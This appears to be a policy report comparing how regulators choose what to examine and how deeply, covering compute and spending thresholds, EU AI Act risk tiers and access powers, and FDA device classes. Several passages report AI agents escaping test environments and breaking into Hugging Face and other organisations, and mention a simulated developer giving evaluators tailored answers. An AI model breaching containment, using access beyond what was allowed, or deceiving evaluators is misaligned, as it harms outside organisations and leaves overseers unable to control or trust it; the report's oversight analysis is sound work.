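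The FRONTIER Act would handle this badly because officials could only raise its thresholds. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take improvements in algorithms into account, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, since a dangerous model then needs less compute. Raising a threshold makes sense when hardware gets cheaper, because otherwise it covers too many companies. The EU can raise or lower its threshold through delegated acts. In Illinois only the legislature can change the threshold, though from 2029 the state's emergency management agency must report every year and recommend any changes to the state's law.

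None of these thresholds counts the compute used when people run the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model that reasons through 100,000 tokens on one problem uses 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 450 million times as many. Yet since late 2024 developers have greatly improved their models' results by letting them reason for longer. Under a training threshold, a model counts as equally risky whether it answers in one sentence or works as an agent for a whole day.

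Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates another gap. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training text, using 8.1 × 10²³ operations, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on that text, using another 4.8 × 10²². The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even if the developer counts the operations used to write the text, as the preamble to the AI Act says it should. The total leaves out the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model, on which the quality of the text depends. The small model won't gain all of the large model's abilities, but it may gain the one that concerned the regulator.

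Some harmful models were never large. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 315 contains nothing similar. A specialised biology model may fall outside the Act however much compute is used to train it, because the Act covers only models designed for general use.

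Thresholds can also catch models that need little attention. Epoch AI looked at video generators as well as language models when it compiled its list, and a large video generator may have few of the abilities that worry legislators most. In the EU, its provider could try to rebut the presumption. In Illinois, a developer that crosses both thresholds has to pay for the audit and cannot get out of it by arguing that its model is harmless.

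### Other ways to choose whom to examine

A regulator could set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of it. The number of models above the threshold would then grow more slowly than under a fixed one. But the regulator would need figures for every large run, including secret ones, and developers could not be sure of their own status, because a competitor's next model might raise the threshold. Models that were once the most advanced could also fall below the threshold as larger ones were trained, though any help they could give with weapons would probably still be dangerous.

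A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, which is much closer to what regulators care about than compute or revenue. It is also far more expensive to apply, because someone has to test the model before deciding whether to examine it. A weak test may miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out, and the result comes only after the developer has trained the model and perhaps begun using it internally. SB 315 combines the two approaches. It uses compute and revenue thresholds to identify developers, then requires those developers to define and publish their own capability thresholds. This keeps the state's costs low but lets each company decide what counts as dangerous.

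A threshold based on user numbers would direct scrutiny to the most widely used models. The EU already does this for large online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users in the Union. But the regulator would have to get the figures from the company and decide whether to count people who unknowingly use the model through another firm's product. A bigger drawback is that an unreleased model has no users. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a user threshold would not have covered them.

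Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulators choose companies rather than models, using a measure such as spending on AI research. A company-level threshold covers internal models, avoids arguments about how to count a distilled model's compute, and changes little from month to month. Regulators can apply it by checking accounts, which is routine work, although a company that also sells phones or advertising has some freedom to decide which costs to label as AI. The threshold would miss a small team that builds something dangerous on a small budget, perhaps by modifying a model whose weights are public.

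Spending looks like the best first filter for a regulator that has to pick one test today, on two conditions. The test must not also require a minimum revenue, and the regulator must be able to add a company that spends less than the threshold when there is specific evidence, such as a test result, a leak or an incident report. The Commission can make similar additions for models.

A small vendor of a CV-screening tool would fall below any spending or compute threshold, and counting its customers could badly understate the tool's effect. If the vendor had only 50 employers as customers and each received 2,000 applications a year, the tool would rank 100,000 applications a year, and few of the applicants would know it existed.

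## Deciding by use: the EU AI Act's risk tiers

For AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, the EU AI Act bases the depth of examination on what the system is for. Software that ranks job applicants belongs to the same tier whether it runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or on a small classifier, and the Act applies even if the vendor is small.

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes four tiers. The top tier is prohibited uses, such as social scoring. These systems are not examined before sale, because no result could make them legal, but authorities can investigate a company they suspect of breaking the ban. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show in a conformity assessment that it meets detailed requirements. For most chatbots and image generators, the only duties concern transparency, such as telling people that they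 are talking to a machine. Everything else, including most office software, needs no assessment. A system can belong to two tiers at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it is AI.

### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. The EU granted most of that pause in the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which took effect six days before the deadline.

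| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent; marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
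| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The CV vendor therefore has almost a year before the high-risk rules apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and on authorities' access to high-risk systems, but those articles have little effect until the rule defining high-risk systems applies.

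A tool already on sale may remain exempt for much longer. The Act covers a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and one lawful sale exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that sold its first copy in November 2027 could still be selling the same design to banks in 2035 without a conformity assessment. Few software products stay the same for that long. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, though the vendor would be the first to judge whether it did.

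Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic and only gain time.

### Taking the CV tool through the procedure

Article 6 of the Act gives two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires an outside check. The second is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The CV tool qualifies under the employment entry, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

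A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

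The vendor should not be able to avoid the high-risk tier by arguing that its tool only prepares work for a recruiter who reads every CV, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly fits that definition. A program that only converted CVs to a common layout would have a much better case for not being high-risk.

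The European Commission was due to give companies guidelines on these questions by 2 February 2026, but it published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft treats AI as high-risk if it materially influences decisions about people's access to jobs, and having a human in the process does not by itself exempt it.

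A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Under the Omnibus, the registration no longer includes a summary of the vendor's grounds or a list of the countries where it sells the system. Outsiders will be able to see which of the four conditions the vendor relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies, which they would most need to know to challenge the exemption.

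If the vendor accepts that its tool is high-risk, it carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under the Act's *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool. Small firms can use a simplified form for the documentation.

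Nobody outside the vendor has to read any of this before the tool goes on sale. The assessment still has some value to a later examiner because it requires the vendor to create and sign records.

A vendor that built its tool on another company's model may lack the information it needs. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the model's supplier will provide, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty. This should help a small vendor with no training records of its own, though such a vendor will have little power to negotiate the details with a large laboratory.

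Under the Act, a vendor looking for bias may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, only where this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. Testing a tool with invented CVs requires no such data. A vendor might have a better reason to use sensitive data if it wanted to know whether its tool had disadvantaged real applicants from an ethnic minority.

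After selling the tool, the vendor must monitor it, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. Serious incidents include breaches of fundamental-rights law, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could qualify. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. But somebody has to notice the discrimination first. One rejected applicant cannot see a pattern, and the employer may not be looking for one.

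### When an outsider has to check

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires an assessment by a notified body for very few of the listed uses. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) always assesses its own system.

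Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are an exception: their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, including when neither exists, a notified body must assess the system. The delay in writing standards could therefore lead to more outside examination of biometric systems than legislators expected. Hiring tools would get no more outside examination, because their vendors assess themselves with or without standards.

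AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure for that product, and the notified body that checks the product can also check the AI. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not in itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If product law lets a manufacturer that applies official standards assess its own product, it may still do so, provided it also applies standards that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

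Under Annex VII, a notified body can access the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can also make a reasoned request for the trained model, including the relevant parameters. Before its first sale, a face-recognition company could therefore have to show its model to an outsider, while the CV vendor does not have to show an outsider anything.

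The Commission can extend this kind of assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation. It must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will struggle to judge self-assessment until authorities have examined a reasonable number of self-assessed systems.

### What an authority may see after sale

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as this is relevant and necessary for their work. Access can be remote, for example through an API. For source code, an authority must make a reasoned request. It gets access only if the code is necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and if tests and checks based on the provider's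 data and documents have been "exhausted or proved insufficient".

These conditions correspond fairly closely to three of the six discovery factors:

| Condition in Article 74 | Nearest discovery factor |
|---|---|
| The provider must open its documentation and datasets | Relative access to information, since only the provider has them |
| Access to these must be relevant and limited to what the task needs | Importance of the discovery |
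| A request for source code must give reasons | Importance of the discovery, which a US requester also has to explain |
| The source code must be necessary to assess conformity | Importance of the discovery, in a stricter form |
| Other tests and checks must have been exhausted or proved insufficient | Burden against benefit, since a cheaper source may answer the question |

Article 74 omits the importance of the issues because the legislators settled that question when they put hiring on the high-risk list. It also omits the amount of money at stake and the provider's resources, so a small vendor cannot refuse access on the grounds of its size.

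Article 74 also sets a stricter order of steps than discovery does. An authority must try less intrusive means before it demands source code, whereas Judge Stein did not hold the publishers suing OpenAI to the least burdensome form of discovery. The authority meets this requirement if the tests so far cannot answer the question, even if it has not run every conceivable test.

Suppose an authority suspects that the CV tool marks down older applicants. Asking for the code before any testing would be poorly justified, so the authority could begin with the technical documentation and the vendor's bias tests, then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the graduation date. If the CV with the earlier date keeps ranking lower and the documents don't explain why, the authority has a good reason to ask for the code that handles dates.

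However, source code may not explain much if the tool is a trained model. The code that runs it can be short and generic, and the reason for a low score may lie in the weights or the training data. Article 74 mentions data and source code but not weights. An authority that wanted the weights would have to rely on its more general powers under EU product law, and the provider could dispute whether those powers cover weights.

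If a laboratory sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the tool would be supervised not by the national authority but by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve documents. A binding demand must state its legal basis and purpose, as in the competition cases. If the AI Office needs a national judge's permission to enter a building, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask about the grounds for suspicion but may not demand the file or review whether the inspection is necessary.

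### Requests from fundamental-rights bodies

A rejected applicant cannot use Article 74 herself, but she can complain to the market surveillance authority or to her country's equality body. Article 77 gives equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to records the Act requires, if they need them for their work. *Article 77* (2024), a commentary on the original provision, explains that the Act is not meant to interfere with the powers these bodies already have.

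artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* prints the old and new wording together. Originally, an equality body could request the documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, it asks the authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary, "without undue delay". The new wording is broader in one respect, because it no longer confines requests to the high-risk uses in Annex III. Equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

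If the documents don't show whether the tool broke the law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for testing, and the authority must organise it within a reasonable time. This is probably the most useful power for the applicant's complaint, because test CVs can reveal an age penalty that the vendor never looked for and so didn't document. But the equality body depends on the authority for both the documents and the tests, and the authority may have more urgent work.

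### How reliably companies classify their systems

The whole procedure depends on how the provider first classifies its own system, and a provider saves money by classifying it as not high-risk. An authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the authority has to find the system first, and a company that decides its product is not on the list of high-risk uses at all does not have to register it.

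Honest companies can also misclassify their systems. Schnitzer and colleagues built an online questionnaire that guides users through the classification and tested it on 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of these employees each classify a real system. Several answered the question about prohibited uses by considering possible misuse instead of the system's intended use, which often led them to the wrong tier. Others could not decide what counted as a "safety component". Of the ten who later answered a survey, five said they felt confident using the tool without help.

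The other 67 employees worked alone. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about whether EU product law requires an outside check. Only six opened an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert very highly.

The study records how difficult employees found the questions and how confident they were, but not how often they were wrong. The data also predate the Omnibus, which rewrote the definition of a safety component because the old one was unclear. The CV vendor has an easier task than many of these employees because the list names recruitment. Its difficult question is whether it qualifies for the exemption, and that is where a mistake would benefit it most.

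*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested how well an AI system could sort invented descriptions of AI systems into the Act's risk tiers. The system looked up passages of the Act before answering. On the high-risk tier it had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.88, so it missed about one high-risk system in eight, and 18 per cent of those it labelled high-risk belonged in other tiers. Each description stated the system's purpose, input data and field of use. Real companies have to establish those facts first, and Schnitzer and colleagues found that people struggled most when a system had many functions or was unfinished. The scores may therefore overstate how well such software would work for a real vendor.

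### Categories that ignore scale

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the tiers rest on an abstract assessment, in which the legislators and the Commission decided in advance which uses are risky. Such an assessment can account for how badly a rejected applicant may suffer, but not how many applicants a particular tool will reject.

Suppose a flaw unfairly pushes 1 per cent of applicants down the list. A tool that ranks 500 applications a year harms five people, and one that ranks 10 million harms 100,000. Both vendors assess their own tools, and an authority has the same rights of access to both. The Act lets smaller companies run simpler quality management systems, but a company with ten employees can rank millions of applicants.

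The tiers also miss dangers that don't come from a particular use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody was using them for hiring, lending or any other listed purpose. The Act leaves these risks mainly to its separate rules on general-purpose models.

Categories are still predictable and easy to apply. A start-up can read Annex III before it writes any code and know that a hiring tool will bring obligations. A regulator needs only a description of the product to place it in a tier, whereas a judge who weighs six factors may need months of argument. Treating tools alike regardless of how many people they affect also has some merit, because someone rejected by a faulty tool is no better off if it rejected few others. The Commission can also correct some of the legislators' guesses by changing the conditions for the exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence.

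These are good reasons to use categories to decide which companies must keep records and assess themselves, but weaker reasons to use them to decide how closely outsiders examine a system. Authorities will have to decide that for each AI system, and it is doubtful that they have the capacity. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It calls for "adequate" resources for the AI Office but doesn't specify how many staff. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staffing, and anyone judging whether the regulatory system works should ask for those reports.

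An authority that cannot examine every hiring tool should probably start with those that rank the most people. The EU database does not show which tools these are, because vendors do not have to report how many people a system affects when they register it. The authority could get a rough figure by asking each registered vendor how many applications its tool ranked last year.

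## Starting with questions and moving to model access: EU powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies use to build hiring tools, chatbots and other products. The European Commission itself supervises the providers of these models, through its AI Office, and has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can send a provider questions and later demand access to the model. The small CV vendor is unlikely to receive such a demand, but if it built its tool on a laboratory's model, it can complain to the Commission about the laboratory.

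### From a letter to a fine

The Commission will usually start with a written request for information. Under Article 91, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documentation the Act requires a provider to draw up and anything else "necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. The Act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate.

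The next step is an evaluation, in which the Commission or its experts examine the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for one. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the answers to its questions were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. On the second ground, it can evaluate the most capable models without sending questions first. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

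| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can obtain or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs to assess compliance, or the panel makes a justified request | Documents and written answers |
| Structured dialogue | Before any request for information, access or measures, if the AI Office wants one | Discussion of the provider's tests and safeguards |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model |
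| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, mitigation of a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the provider acted intentionally or negligently | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission must state its purpose when it requests information, and must also give reasons when it requests access to the model.

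The Commission also needs an evaluation before it can make a provider mitigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern", so written answers alone are not enough. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, which is odd because that is a harsher measure. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

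ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the same maximum fine for a provider that breaks its main duties, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. A provider therefore has less to gain from silence than a company in an EU competition case, where joining a cartel risks a fine of 10 per cent of turnover but refusing to cooperate risks only 1 per cent, so a guilty company may find it cheaper to stay silent.

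### What access to the model can include

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) laid down the details in July. Its first article limits it to model evaluations and to proceedings that may lead to a fine.

Under Article 2, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools and components the provider has to make available, as well as the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, which matter a great deal for tests of agents because an agent calls the model many times to finish one task. An evaluation with 10,000 tasks and 50 calls per task needs 500,000 calls. That takes about six days at 60 calls a minute and about five weeks at ten.

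The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include an API, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can have every level of access the provider's employees have, and the wording allows for more. The provider must not impose constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

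An API will usually be enough to test whether a released model refuses to help with a cyberattack. The AI Office would probably need the weights to learn what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed its safeguards. An escape from a test environment is harder to investigate, because the cause may be how somebody configured a network. Article 92 provides for access to the model but does not mention interviews, so the Commission could obtain the weights and still have no power under that article to question the engineer who set up the test.

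The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them. A dishonest one could give the examiner tailored answers, as the simulated developer did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

Switching off a developer's logs creates a risk, because the developer may rely on them to notice someone copying the weights or an agent trying to escape. Evaluators who have them switched off should keep their own logs and watch them during the test.

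The first recital in the regulation's preamble mentions proportionality as a reason why the Commission must specify the means, components and conditions of access. This is a much weaker requirement than proportionality in US discovery. Article 2 only requires access to suit the evaluation's objectives, which the Commission chooses, and does not mention the burden on the provider.

Article 2 also sets no order of preference, so the Commission can ask for a model's weights without first trying an API. A national authority that wants a hiring tool's source code, by contrast, must try other means first. A precise demand still gives the developer some protection, because the developer knows exactly what it must open up and can challenge any excessive part in the EU courts. Those courts have annulled a demand in a competition case because the Commission explained it poorly.

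### Outside experts and emergency orders

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally advertises for them and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. That seems sensible, because many people who know how to test the most capable models learned how by working with the laboratories. Before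 appointing the investigators who examined the Hugging Face incident, for instance, the Commission would probably have to weigh the API credits they accepted from OpenAI.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard will make it hard for a provider to remove a critical expert.

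Article 5 lets the Commission send questions and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings starts the process that can lead to a fine but does not expand the Commission's power to investigate. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. It does not have to evaluate the model first, and Article 5 sets no limit on how long the order can last.

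A developer might challenge this power because the Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and blocking a release arguably goes well beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

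Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports an interview that week in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests. The Commission wanted to know how laboratories protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name any recipients.

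Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It covered the Hugging Face breach and an incident in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Euronews, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, so it sent formal requests.

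The August and October accounts are easy to confuse. Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin on the day of the Euronews report, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that she did not name the companies. She listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which were also the subjects of the August questions.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients of the questions about the incidents. It also reports that the panel had contributed questions to these requests since a special meeting on 9 October. At least some of the questions must therefore have come after that meeting, so they cannot have been in the August letters. The statement gives no exact date for the requests.

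The Commission asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. Asking for every instance is a good way to deal with information asymmetry, because the AI Office can ask without knowing what happened. A company could still leave incidents out by reading "breached containment" narrowly, so the request should define the term.

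By early December the Commission had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission does not appear to have demanded access to either company's models.

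### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Both incidents happened in tests, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* includes both that definition and the Commission's power to evaluate models.

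Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put into service an agent that escaped from a test, and that the law was not written with such escapes in mind. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and the Commission's answer.

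An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. However, the official thinks the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell seems to have the better argument about the escaped models themselves, because nobody had placed them on the market. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Under the official's reading, the Commission's powers would also depend on who was harmed, so the same failure of containment would fall outside the Act if it harmed only an Australian company with no European customers.

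The Commission has a narrower argument that looks stronger. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies already sell models in the EU, and the Act requires them to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. That duty has to cover some of what happens during testing. If a laboratory cannot contain its agents in a test, that is also evidence about how well it manages the risks of the models it sells.

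The narrower argument would probably be enough to support the questions, because a request under Article 91 only has to help the Commission assess a provider's compliance. Access to the escaped model could be much harder to get. Article 92 covers general-purpose AI models, and the company could argue that a research model it never released does not meet the definition. If that argument succeeded, the Commission might be unable to test the escaped model, even though it could test every model the company sells.

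On 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Whether the rules are adequate for a model that a laboratory uses only internally depends on the EU courts accepting something like the official's reading.

### Going deeper on the strength of the developer's answers

Starting with questions spares most developers an unnecessary intrusion. A written answer takes far less work than an evaluation, exposes no weights and may settle the matter. It also commits the developer to an account of the facts. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer, and it can reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete or wrong information.

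The weakness is that the AI Office decides whether to look deeper partly based on the developer's own answers. It can easily see that a late or evasive answer is insufficient, but a detailed false answer will look sufficient. The developer may believe the false answer too, as OpenAI could have during the week before it learned of the Hugging Face breach.

The AI Office can partly avoid this problem by using its power to evaluate a model for systemic risk even when the answers look satisfactory. It can also receive alerts from the scientific panel, and according to Mätzler it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models. These sources all depend on someone outside the developer's management noticing and reporting a problem.

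A shortage of staff could also keep the AI Office from going beyond questions. Before it gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July Virkkunen announced a plan to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, which is meant to be in operation by 2027. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the AI Office has not evaluated a model because the developer's answers were good or because it lacked the staff. If the Office still evaluates no models after the expansion, a lack of staff won't be a convincing explanation.

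The question about containment breaches is an early test of this approach. If a victim or former employee reveals a breach that happened before a company replied but was missing from its reply, then the reply was incomplete, and the AI Office may have relied on it. One omission could be an oversight, but several, with no evaluation afterwards, would show that the questions were not working. Experts on the scientific panel have already raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

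Long delays would be another bad sign. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and in December the Commission was still assessing replies. If the Commission regularly gets access only after a developer has replaced the model, it will be testing a different model from the one that caused the incident. Its first letter about an incident should therefore ask the developer to keep the model version and the logs.

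False answers that nobody has reason to doubt are the hardest failure to detect. The AI Office could look for them by evaluating a few randomly chosen models with systemic risk, whatever their providers had written. Suppose there are 20 such models and the answers about four of them are seriously wrong. If the AI Office picked five at random, the chance of missing all four would be 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16, or about 28 per cent. That leaves a 72 per cent chance of examining at least one of them, though the evaluation would still have to uncover the error.

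The Commission would have to justify the random choice in its reasons for requesting access, and a provider whose answers looked sound might challenge it. But the results would be useful. If the evaluations often contradicted the written answers, the AI Office should demand access sooner, and if they rarely did, it could rely on questions alone for more developers.

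## How medical device, banking and aviation regulators set the depth

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bank supervisors and aviation authorities have spent decades deciding how deeply to examine a product or company. They all start from the harm a failure could do, much as the EU AI Act does with its risk tiers. But they differ greatly in how they treat new technology, which matters for AI because so many cases are new.

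### Medical devices: three classes and a comparison

The FDA assigns every type of medical device to one of three classes. Class I covers low-risk items such as bandages, most of which go on sale without any review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most software that reads medical scans. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or whose failure could seriously injure them, such as replacement heart valves. The manufacturer works out which type its device belongs to, and the FDA can disagree. A device unlike anything already on the market automatically goes into class III by law, even if it looks harmless, and the manufacturer has to ask the FDA to move it to a lower class.

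| Route to market | Who uses it | What the FDA examines |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Most class II devices | A comparison with a device already on sale, laboratory tests and software documentation; clinical data in some cases |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device's own risks and benefits, usually with clinical data |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Full clinical trial results, manufacturing methods and usually the factory |

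In a 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety question, and data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective. The De Novo route is for devices with no predicate, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) explains. In premarket approval, the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on comparison with a predicate. The standard fee for a 510(k) is 4.5 per cent of the fee for premarket approval, and the De Novo fee is 30 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much the work differs.

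FDA reviewers read the manufacturer's account of its design and tests, in more detail if a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone. They don't routinely get a model's source code or weights on any of these routes.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, through the De Novo route. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to screen for a disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the system correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild damage and 89.5 per cent of those without it. The decision created a new class II category, so competitors could file a 510(k) comparing their products with IDx-DR.

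Performance can decline over a chain of such comparisons. Suppose reviewers accept any device that detects up to two percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, because a study of practical size cannot rule out a difference that small. After five generations, the newest device could be ten points worse than the first, even though each one passed. Reviewers can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum or by comparing each device with the best earlier one.

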